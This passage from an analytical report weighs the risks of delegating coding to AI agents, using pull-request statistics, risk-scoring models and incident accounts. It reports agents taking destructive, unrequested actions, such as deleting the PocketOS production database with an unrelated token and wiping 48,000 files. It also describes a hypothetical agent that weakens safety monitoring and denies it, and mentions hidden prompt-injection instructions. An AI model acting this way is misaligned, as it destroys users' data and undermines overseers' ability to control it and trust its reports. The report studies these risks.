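Kraishan also searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for security smells, patterns of text that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of humans'. The odds were 37% lower for agents (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.85).

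Most of the difference came from agents less often writing passwords and keys into the code (0.9% of pull requests, against 2.2% for people) and less often using commands that run arbitrary text as a program. Codex again dominates the average, with 59% of the agents' pull requests in this part of the study. Its smell rate was 2.5%, while Claude Code's was 9.5%, about twice the human rate. Longer changes have more places for a smell to appear, and per line of code the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

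Searching for patterns is a crude method. An early version of one search counted ordinary file references as a weakness, which inflated that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. The method also can't find a weakness that looks like normal code. If an agent forgot to check that a customer owns an order before displaying it, the code would contain no suspicious text to match. The odds ratio therefore supports only the claim that these agents' pull requests less often contained eight recognizable kinds of weakness, not that their code is harder to break into.

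*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites two much higher figures. In a test by Wessling, 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks, and a survey by Schreiber and Tippe found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of AI-attributed Python files on GitHub. These figures don't contradict Kraishan's 2.9%, because code samples, files and pull requests are different units. The paper cites no human rate measured the same way for either figure, so they can't show whether agents are worse than people.

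### What does the reviewing cost?

A low revert rate may be partly due to careful review. In the study of production C++, AI-generated changes had slightly fewer reverts than human ones but drew 1.92 times as many comment threads that the author had to resolve before merging. They also failed to build about 1.3 times as often. If a company cut back on review to save time because few changes were being reverted, reverts could increase.

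Kraishan found that Copilot's pull requests in public repositories received an average of 3.6 human reviews each. Claude Code's pull requests had the longest median wait for a first review, 12.6 hours, perhaps because the pull requests were so long. The review records cover 5% to 51% of pull requests, depending on the agent, and none written by humans, so they can't show whether agents make more work for reviewers than people do.

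The volume of code is growing too. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the average human-submitted change roughly doubled in length in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the researchers attribute more than 80% of the growth to agents. Together, these increases imply about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes that reviewers reached within 24 hours fell.

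Reviewers may also need to know code that the change doesn't touch, as the shop's reviewer needed to know the list of discount codes. Farrag measured how often reviewers mention such code in pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026, the most recent data of any study here. Of 92,042 review comments on agents' changes, 6.5% named an existing file, function or similar item outside the change. The odds of a comment doing so rose by 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository, which would take 6.5% to about 8.6%. Most of the rise seems to occur between small repositories and those with a few thousand code files. The estimate for larger repositories is imprecise.

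Human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the need for outside knowledge seems to come more from the codebase than from the agent. However, Farrag counted only comments that reviewers wrote. The shop's reviewer wrote none, so a connection missed in that way would not appear in the data.

### How can a company score its own changes?

These public figures don't measure the risk at any particular company, because companies differ in their code, tests and reviewers. With enough records of its own, a company can estimate which changes are most likely to cause problems. Meta does this with its Diff Risk Score, which predicts whether a code change (a "diff") will cause a serious incident.

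To build such a score, engineers first trace past incidents to the changes that caused them, which experts at Meta do by hand. They then collect what was known about every change at the time of merging and train a model to tell the harmful ones from the rest. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe two main versions. The simpler one is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Its inputs include:

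- how much of each file the change alters, and how many files it touches
- how complex those files are, and how many people have edited them
- whether the same file or folder was involved in an earlier incident
- whether the code belongs to a critical service
- how many changes the author has made before

The other version is a language model that reads the change's title, its test plan and the code itself.

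The researchers trained both models on 855,282 changes from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023. Testing on later changes reflects real use, where a model can be trained only on past incidents. Of the test changes, 305 (0.17%) caused incidents.

| Changes flagged | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
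| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Flagging 5% of changes at random would catch about 5% of incidents, so the language model did roughly five times better than chance. Still, only 80 of the roughly 9,050 changes it ranked in the riskiest 5% caused an incident. That rate, one in 113, justifies a closer look at those changes but not a ban on them. The half it ranked safer still contained 35 incidents, about one in every 2,600 changes. In a second part of Meta whose code the model hadn't trained on, the riskiest 5% of changes included 21.9% of incidents.

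Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, built a risk score for code changes at Amazon's Prime Video that doesn't use the history of the person who wrote the change. It flagged 79% of the harmful changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were harmful. The test was easier than Meta's, though the results look far better. About 5% of the changes had caused incidents, compared with 0.17% at Meta, and the researchers tested the model on held-back parts of the same dataset instead of on later changes. The complexity of the code predicted incidents much better than the number of lines changed, so a reviewer who worries only about long changes may approve a short, complex one that is risky.

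A small company may not have enough incidents to train a model. Meta's training data contained 1,981 incidents. The online shop, with 5,000 changes a year and a fault in 1% of them, would need about 40 years to collect that many. It could match Prime Video's 149 in three years, but by then it would probably be using different agents. It would be simpler to start by counting faults separately for each kind of task, since an agent that is excellent at updating text may be poor at changing payment code.

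Meta similarly lets some of its own agent's changes skip human review, according to Adams and colleagues. The agent works from runbooks, which are standing instructions for one type of task. A runbook's changes qualify only if the runbook has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and has few reverts. Each change must also have a low enough risk score and pass other automatic checks. The system, called RADAR, handles some human-written changes too. It has merged more than 331,000 changes, and those it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. But Meta selected them because they looked safe, so the figures don't show what would happen if riskier changes skipped review.

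Meta also uses the score to decide where to add scrutiny. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues ran a randomized trial on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%, assigning an extra reviewer to about half. Developers abandoned 13% more of the changes with an extra reviewer, and 9.6% more of those changes finished below the high-risk threshold. Because the trial didn't measure incidents, it can't rule out that some developers learned to lower the score without making their changes safer.

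Meta's 2024 test has two further limits for anyone delegating to agents. People wrote most software in 2022 and 2023, and a model that learned from their mistakes may misjudge the mistakes agents make. A company would therefore need to retrain and retest the model on recent changes. The test also counted each incident once, regardless of cost, so the 35 incidents in the safer half could have included the most expensive one.

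## Which risks escape measurement, and what have incidents shown?

Merge rates, revert rates and Meta's risk score cover only submitted changes, so they leave out any harm an agent does to other systems while it works. Most of the public evidence of that harm consists of individual stories from people who lost data, the companies that stored it and the journalists who wrote about it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

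On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a kind of password that programs use to send commands, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without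 realising that it could also delete production data. The agent deleted the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds.

Railway stored a volume's backups inside the same volume, so the backups were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the software had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

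Crane announced on April 27 that the data had been recovered, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, explains that the company also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it. The agent's command took effect immediately, but Railway has since added the same delay to such commands.

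Reports differ on which credential the agent found. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, September 2026) describes a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud. Smith's version is almost certainly wrong, because Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token and Railway received the command.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. According to Abdelwahab, customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging, though the setup steps didn't make this choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works, but none seems to provide the token Crane needed, one that could edit production domains but not delete production data.

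The agent's reasons are less certain than its actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. A language model writes such explanations after the event, and they may not match what produced the command.

### Two more deletions

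In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, written for a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) relays a developer's Reddit post. In July 2026 the developer asked Claude Opus 5 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. The agent had a direct connection to the production database and permission to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

It used Prisma, a tool that can rebuild a database's structure from saved steps. To check the steps, Prisma replays them in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools, and began rebuilding from an outdated set of steps. Two tables were lost entirely because the old steps didn't include them. Backups and other copies covered most of the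 content, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. The accident closely resembles the one at the imaginary shop, whose tests emptied whichever database they were connected to.

The largest deletion by number of files came in September, when another developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the agent had completed most of its other tasks successfully.

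The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the script followed them into the working project and erased files there. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of them from the old mirror. The other 48,218 were live files, by the developer's count. The script also damaged the local history that Git, the version-control program, keeps for restoring earlier versions. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent reported the damage only after the script had finished.

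The size of that loss is the developer's own count, and nobody has independently confirmed it. The only source is a Reddit post, which its author had deleted by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* appeared on September 25. The mechanism is plausible, since a script that treats links as folders would cause this kind of loss.

### How many tasks went well?

People hear about these three cases because something went wrong, and hardly anyone posts about an agent that refreshed a test folder without trouble. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records PocketOS as a single incident but does not give the number of times agents have used Railway and deleted nothing. An incident list like this can grow because agents are becoming more dangerous or because more people are using them.

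To turn news reports into a rate, an analyst would need two more numbers. Let N be the number of publicly reported accidents in a year, s the share of accidents that become public, and T the number of tasks agents performed. The chance of an accident per task is then:

N / (s × T)

Suppose the news has reported 10 accidents caused by coding agents. If agents performed 100 million tasks and 1% of accidents became public, the chance of an accident is one in 100,000 per task. If they performed 10 billion tasks and half of accidents became public, it is one in 500 million. The 10 reports fit both estimates equally well, so for a shop that would lose $5 million if its order history were lost, the expected loss per task could be anywhere from one cent to $50.

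Better records could supply the missing numbers. The companies that run agents can count tasks, and hosting companies can count deletions. Railway's 48-hour delay also creates a new source of data, because a deletion that a customer quickly undoes is an accident that caused no loss. Such near misses should be more common than disasters, so it would take less time to estimate their rate reliably. But hosts would first need a way to distinguish agents' commands from others, since Railway's system handled the PocketOS command as it would any other program's.

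The count should also separate out the tasks in which the agent got stuck. The PocketOS incident began when a credential didn't match, and the September incident began when a script couldn't do the job. Both times the agent improvised. If agents meet such an obstacle in one task out of 50, the shop's 1,000 clean tasks contain only about 20 relevant trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate in those is about 14%. A log that records when an agent got stuck and what it tried next would be more useful than a longer log without those details.

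### The same command, a different loss

The shop couldn't calculate its expected loss even from a reliable rate across all users, because the damage depends on which credentials an agent can find and which backups survive. On Saturday, PocketOS thought it had permanently lost three months of reservations. By Monday it had its data back, and the lasting damage was the outage, the repair work and any loss of customer trust. Neither Crane nor Railway gave a dollar figure.

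Incident databases can preserve the early version of a story. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. Railway reversed that loss, but a researcher who estimated accident severity from entries like this would count it as permanent. With fat-tailed losses, a few such mistakes about the largest cases could greatly change the average.

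The size of a possible loss is mostly unmeasured, but a company's engineers can estimate much of it before an accident. They can search the agent's machine for tokens, look up what each one permits and try restoring a backup. PocketOS would have learned about its domain token this way, and it might have learned of the off-site backups by asking Railway earlier.

The estimate soon goes out of date, because anyone can add a new token to a file. It can also miss indirect routes. An engineer who listed the folders in the September mirror would have thought they were safe to delete unless the list also showed where the 614 junctions led.

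### New models and shared faults

The April accident involved Claude Opus 4.6, and the July accident involved Claude Opus 5. A careful study of Opus 4.6 completed in the three months between them might have been out of date by the time it was published.

Suppose the shop moves to a new model every four months. At 5,000 tasks a year, it completes about 1,670 with each model, and if all go well, the upper bound on the rate of destructive actions is about one in 560. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take six years with the same model, so the shop can't get there even if its engineers keep careful records.

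The model can change during a job. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the developer to Claude Opus 4.8 before the deletion, which may have contributed. Logs should record which model issued each command, because the model named at the start of a session may have been replaced.

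If a model's users pooled their records, they would find common faults sooner, because together they complete more tasks in a day than the shop does in years. Engineers can also give each new model the same set of jobs in a throwaway copy of their systems. Both methods measure faults that are common or that somebody thought to test for. The shop still can't measure the chance of a one-in-a-million action in its own systems, because the model will be gone long before there is enough data.

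Pooling is also limited because many teams use the same model and so share its faults. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a database in a given year. If the accidents are independent, an average of one company a year loses a database, and ten or more do so in the same year about once every nine million years. Suppose instead that all the risk comes from a single hidden fault that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of striking every company. Each company's risk and the average number of losses stay the same, but no company loses a database in about 999 years out of 1,000, and all 1,000 companies lose one in the remaining year.

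The difference matters to an insurer, to a hosting company that would receive 1,000 requests for recovery at once, and to customers who planned to switch to a competitor if their supplier failed. A company can't tell the two situations apart from its own log. Recording more tasks hardly helps, because each model version counts as only one trial for a fault that comes with the model. After 12 versions without such a fault, the upper bound on the chance that the next version has one is still about 22%.

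Records from many companies could reveal smaller faults that coding agents share, such as treating directory junctions as folders, early enough to correct them, but the probability of a large simultaneous failure would remain unmeasurable.

### What counts as caused by AI?

Counting accidents also requires a rule for which ones to blame on agents. People disagree about who was to blame for the PocketOS deletion. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab blamed the agent's misinterpretation of its task and the broad token, but conceded that Railway's command should have allowed an undo. Much of the internet blamed Crane, a view quoted in the title of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("it's entirely this guy's fault"). The maker of Prisma, the tool in the July case, attributes such losses to tools: "These catastrophic failures aren't really agent failures. They're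 tool failures" (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*).

A public dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times centred on the same problem. Four people told the newspaper that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had been down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees called this the second recent disruption to involve AI tools.

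Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption affected only the service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had occurred elsewhere in Amazon. In its written reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

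The argument resumed in March 2026, after four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's shopping site. One of them stopped shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or accessing their accounts for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes the Financial Times's report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before staff were due to discuss it. They may have done so because it was true but embarrassing, or because they had checked it and found it false.

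Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also denied adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. CNBC, which had obtained internal documents, reported that a senior executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Both statements can be true if the friction applied to every change, whether or not AI was involved. Amazon had also introduced peer review for production access after the December disruption, without limiting it to AI.

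Only Amazon can see its logs, but it also sells coding agents and has a reason to defend them. The newspaper had sources inside the company, though Amazon says the newspaper later corrected some of its first claims. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, and even if both sides agreed on the facts, the number of incidents would depend on what "caused by AI" means. By Amazon's account of what happened in March, the number is zero if the phrase means that AI wrote the faulty code, and one if it means that an AI tool played any part.

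The chance of an outage like the one in December is the chance that a role permits the damage, multiplied by the chance that whoever holds the role then does it. Suppose the permissions are wrong in one task out of 100, and that with the wrong permissions, a person deletes the environment in one task out of 100,000 and an agent in one out of 1,000. The overall chance would be one in 10 million for a person and one in 100,000 for an agent, so delegating the work would make the outage 100 times more likely. Amazon's explanation would still be right in both cases, because correcting the role would prevent either outage.

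Nobody in the dispute published the second factor for either people or agents. Analysts can't work it out from an incident report that gives a single cause, but they could from records of who or what issued each command, which model was running, which credential allowed the action and which check was missing. They could then apply their own definitions and compare people and agents with the same access. This risk is unmeasured, and most of the obstacles to measuring it are commercial.

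### Attackers adapt

An attack can do more harm than an accident because an intruder who finds a token like PocketOS's can look for the database whose loss would hurt most. Attackers can also manipulate the agent itself by hiding instructions in a web page or bug report that it reads during a task.

Railway, the company at the centre of the PocketOS case, was attacked in October 2026. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that the intruder combined several weaknesses and moved from system to system. Railway's engineers noticed about six and a half hours after the first break-in. The intruder obtained and decrypted some customers' variables, the settings where software often keeps its passwords, in up to about 100,000 workspaces. A customer could have been affected even after removing every stray token from its own machines.

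Engineers can learn from records of attacks which methods to block and how quickly they notice an intruder. But these records are a poor basis for predicting how often attacks will succeed next year, and even a complete history would not make that probability measurable, because attackers read about the same defences and change their methods.

### Good conduct before the exception

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to fix whatever is slowing the test runs. The company's safety monitoring is one of the causes, so the agent takes the instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring, and later denies doing so. The engineers may conclude that the agent's only fault was pursuing its task too persistently.

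Even that harmless explanation is a problem for anyone relying on a track record. An over-persistent agent removes whatever keeps it from finishing a task, but when nothing does, it behaves like an agent that respects limits. Even after 1,000 such tasks, an observer couldn't tell which kind of agent it was until the monitoring first slowed it down.

Weakened monitoring also makes the record less reliable. If an agent turns off part of a log before doing something harmful, the log may show nothing wrong, and the agent's own report can't fill the gap if agents sometimes deny what they did. Engineers need a record the agent can't alter, such as the hosting company's copy of the commands the company received.

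Testers can look for this behaviour by giving agents obstacles in a copy of the system, and better records of those tests would help. But a clean result covers only the obstacles the testers thought of, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Past conduct can't usefully bound the risk of behaviour that might appear only in an untried situation.

### Harm that arrives late

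Some damage takes longer to appear than anyone has been watching for it. An engineer who delegates a change may never learn how the new code works. Over a year or two, a team can end up with software that runs well but that no one on the team can explain. This becomes a problem when something breaks in a way the agent can't fix, or when the team has to make a decision that depends on why the code was written as it was.

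The shop might discover this when tax rules change and nobody knows why its discounts apply before tax on some products and after tax on others. A revert count wouldn't show the problem, because every change that led to it was acceptable when someone merged it. Kraishan followed changes for 90 days, which would catch about 8% of such problems if they arrived at a steady rate over three years.

Longer records would help, but they would describe agents and habits that the team had already abandoned. Comparison groups may also disappear if few teams still write most of their own code. A company can detect a loss of understanding before it does harm by asking engineers every few months to diagnose a planted fault without an agent, and recording how long they take. A rise from one hour to six would show such a loss.

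A company can measure how well its engineers understand its code today, but it can't predict from today's records how much that understanding will matter in three years. A future agent might maintain the code so well that the engineers' ignorance does little harm, or it might fail during an outage when they need to take over.

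## How does context decide how much risk is acceptable?

When engineers decide what to delegate, they have to rely on records that will never cover everything that could go wrong. How much the gaps matter depends on the task. A risk estimate that is far too rough for a payment system can be good enough for a weekend project, even when the same agent does both jobs.

### Böckeler's three questions

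In *I still care about the code* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, says she decides how closely to supervise an agent by asking how likely it is to make a mistake, how bad the mistake would be and whether she would notice it. To judge how bad a mistake would be, she imagines being on call for failures and asks when she would be willing to deploy a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines.

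The likelihood of a mistake depends on the agent, the difficulty of the problem and whether the agent has the information it needs. It also depends on how clearly the engineer knows what they want. In a keynote at Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026), Böckeler said that if she doesn't yet know exactly what she wants, she won't let an agent work alone for half an hour, because the whole run may be wasted.

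*When Should You Trust AI-Generated Code?*, by Programmer DD, summarizes *To vibe or not to vibe*, a post from Martin Fowler's website that breaks the same questions into smaller ones. These include whether the codebase is tidy or tangled, how many other components rely on the code, and whether tests cover it. The engineer can skip review if a mistake is unlikely, harmless and easy to notice, as long as the software works, but a change needs intensive review and a fallback if a mistake is likely, serious and hard to notice.

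Most work falls between these extremes. In the post's example, a team used AI to write a specification of an old system before replacing it. The team rated all three risks as medium. The model struggled to follow instructions, and the team couldn't see all of the old code. Thousands of outside partners relied on the system, though it was fairly simple. The team had no tests to check the specification against. It therefore ran its prompts several times and studied the compiled program for clues. It also planned to consult people who knew the business and to write tests comparing the old system with the new one.

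The ratings were useful because each one led the team to act. But they are weak measurements, since the potential losses from two "medium" projects could easily differ a hundredfold.

Böckeler's estimates have improved with practice. In InfoQ's *From MCP and Vibe Coding to Harness Engineering*, she describes getting faster at the assessment and says that judging what AI will get wrong takes experience that can't be gained from a book. Experience teaches most about frequent mistakes. An engineer who has seen an agent mishandle dates 20 times will check for that mistake the next time, but nobody learns from experience to anticipate a mistake that happens once in 30,000 tasks.

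Engineers may also overestimate how much they would notice. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, cites psychological studies in which people judged their own knowledge poorly. A reviewer may think they understand a change because it is easy to read.

### A rule for average outcomes

Someone who cares only about average outcomes can combine the three answers in one rule, which is to delegate if:

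S − C − qL > 0

S is the value of the time the agent saves, C is the cost of checking its work, and L is the average loss when a fault escapes. The probability of an escape is q (e in the shop's earlier formula). Böckeler's questions about likelihood and noticing both help estimate q, and her question about severity gives L. If the agent could also do damage while it works, the engineer should subtract the average cost of that damage too.

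Rearranging the rule gives the highest acceptable escape probability:

q < (S − C) / L

Suppose the agent saves $400 of an engineer's time and checking costs $100, so S − C is $300. The table shows how small q must then be, how many clean, comparable changes it takes to show this using the rule of three, and how long a company that makes 5,000 changes a year would need to collect them.

| Loss if a fault escapes | Highest acceptable q | Clean changes needed | Time needed |
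|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 10% | about 30 | 2 days |
| $300,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 7 months |
| $3 million | 0.01% | about 30,000 | 6 years |

In a month, a hobbyist could make the 30 changes needed to measure an agent's risk in a weekend project. A payments team with $3 million at stake would need six years of clean changes, and would replace its agent many times before then. The same agent's risk can therefore be measurable in the weekend project but not in the payment system. A team with $300,000 at stake is a borderline case because it would need seven months of clean changes with one model, which it might manage, but not if it upgrades every four months.

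The rule of three gives the highest plausible failure rate, so it is a stricter test than an average. A Bayesian who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would estimate a rate of 0.01% after about 10,000 clean changes, which would still take two years.

The rule also helps determine how much review to pay for. Suppose another $100 of review would lower q from 2% to 1%. That would avoid an average loss of $30 when L is $3,000, which is less than the review costs, but $3,000 when L is $300,000. Osmani similarly argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the review a change needs depends almost entirely on its blast radius, and that alarming figures from large companies and overwhelmed open-source projects mostly don't apply to one person writing software for a handful of users. However, a large blast radius justifies more review only if the reviewer has a reasonable chance of finding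 the fault.

To allow for engineers' own mistakes, q should be the agent's escape probability minus the engineer's. If the two are equal, q is zero and only S − C matters. Small differences are hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 1.1%, a company would need more than 160,000 changes from the agent and as many from engineers.

### Can the damage be undone?

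The shop's discount error cost $4,000 a day, or $12,000 over three days. With S − C at $300, the acceptable escape probability for a $12,000 loss is 2.5%. If the shop compared each day's discounts with the previous week's and caught the error after one day, the loss would fall to $4,000 and the acceptable probability would rise to 7.5%, even with the same agent and reviewer.

Reverting the change stops the loss but doesn't recover the money, since the shop can't reasonably ask customers to return their discounts. An engineer can estimate L more realistically by imagining the revert has already happened and listing the harm that remains. That list would be empty for a wrong button color but would include nearly all of the harm from a leak of home addresses.

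Faster coding makes some mistakes easier to undo. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, relays an argument by Jenny Wen, a design leader at Anthropic. In his account, companies plan designs carefully because spending three months building the wrong thing is a disaster, so designers can take more risks if building takes much less time. This holds for a bad idea that the team abandons before release, but rebuilding quickly does little to help someone whose address has already leaked.

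The loss can also grow after an engineer has decided to delegate. Suppose someone vibe codes a tool to track their own working hours, and a year later the company uses it to calculate everybody's pay. The code and its faults are the same, but L may be 100 times larger. *Fragments* (2026), a post on Fowler's website, compares vibe coding with spreadsheets, which are often built with little testing or control but which many businesses use for important decisions. It also warns that solutions can go wrong when people apply them in a new context. Engineers therefore need to repeat the assessment when new people start to rely on the software.

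### Where averages mislead

Averaging gains and losses works only if gains elsewhere can make up for a loss, and they can't if the loss ends the business. Suppose the shop's agent has a one in 20,000 chance per task of wiping the order history, and the loss would be $5 million. The average loss is $250 per task, so if S − C is $300, the shop gains an average of $50 per task and should delegate under the rule. But at 5,000 tasks a year, a shop that follows the rule and delegates every task is slightly more likely than not to lose its order history within three years and go out of business.

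An investor who owned 100 such shops might accept those odds, because the gains at most of them could cover the losses at a few. But if all 100 used the same model, one hidden fault could affect them all at once, so the investor would be less protected than expected from the average.

L is hard to estimate when a few faults cost far more than the rest. Suppose 99% of escaped faults cost $3,000 each and 1% cost $3 million. The average is then about $33,000, and the highest acceptable escape probability drops from 10% to 0.9%. If the expensive kind makes up 2% of faults, that probability drops to 0.5%. Telling 1% from 2% would take records of hundreds of escaped faults, which few companies have. If engineers can put a ceiling on the loss, they can use it as L and err on the safe side.

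The rule can also leave out other people's losses. Suppose a fault in the shop's software leaks 10,000 customers' addresses. The shop spends $50,000 on the response, and each customer suffers $40 worth of trouble, or $400,000 in total. The shop would accept an escape probability of 0.6% if it counted only its own costs, but less than 0.07% if it also counted its customers' losses.

Even the larger total doesn't make the trade fair, because the shop keeps the saved time while its customers bear most of the harm. Willison is happy for people to vibe code tools whose bugs can hurt only themselves, but calls vibe coding software for other people "grossly irresponsible". *Vibe Coding* is slightly more permissive, also allowing it when the bugs can hurt a close group of collaborators who understand and accept the risks.

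Shoppers have never approved individual engineering decisions, and human-written code can leak their addresses too. They can reasonably expect the shop to take ordinary care, whether a person or an agent writes the code. Their consent matters most when delegation exposes them to more risk than ordinary care would allow. The travelers whose bookings disappeared in the PocketOS deletion had not agreed to let an agent have access to a token that could delete those bookings, and most had probably never heard of PocketOS.

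Legal duties can rule out an option whatever its average outcome. PCI DSS, the security standard that card companies impose on businesses handling card payments, requires a review of custom software before release. A payments team must do that review even if S − C − qL comes out higher without it. EU data protection law requires companies that handle personal data to provide security appropriate to the risk. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, so a consumer harmed by a defect doesn't need to prove that the maker was careless. A company that delegates coding to an agent keeps these duties, because the agent can't be held legally responsible.

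### How much time does the agent save?

The rule also requires an estimate of S, which engineers can badly misjudge. In early 2025, the research group METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 of their own tasks, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). For a task that normally takes five hours at $100 an hour, a developer would have believed that AI saved $100 when it had added $95 to the cost.

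That result comes from 16 developers using tools that are now very old. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79% and finds the data compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns. The trial's more lasting lesson is that developers can be wrong about whether a tool sped them up or slowed them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

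METR considers these results unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the largest time savings. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

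More recent estimates of the time saved are larger. In a survey published that May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was worth as much as before, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree.

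The survey's gap between speed and value affects how S should be calculated in the rule. Suppose an agent spends an hour building a tool that would have taken an engineer 20 hours. At $100 an hour, the apparent saving is close to $2,000. But if the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on it, S is only what the tool is worth, which might be $150.

S also falls as the cost of running the agent rises. In a keynote, Böckeler mentioned a report of developers spending $500 a day on AI. For someone who delegates ten tasks a day, that is $50 a task.

 

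Reviewers also have more to check when agents work alone for longer. In DevClass' *AI for software developers is in a 'dangerous state'* (2026), Böckeler says, "The longer it goes without supervision, the more I have to review afterwards."

Errors in estimating S have a large effect because the rule subtracts the cost of checking, C, from S. If the saving is really $200 instead of $400, S − C falls from $300 to $100, and the acceptable escape probability falls by two-thirds. If the saving is less than $100, delegating loses money even when the agent never makes a mistake.

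### Does a good record justify less checking?

An engineer can raise S − C by checking less, and a run of good results makes that tempting. In *Will the future of software development run on vibes?*, Willison (2025) insisted that developers must be accountable for the code they produce. By May 2026 he had stopped reading every line that agents wrote for him, even in production software. He was confident that Claude Code would get simple jobs right, such as fetching records from a database and returning them in a standard format, but he still felt guilty about using code he hadn't reviewed.

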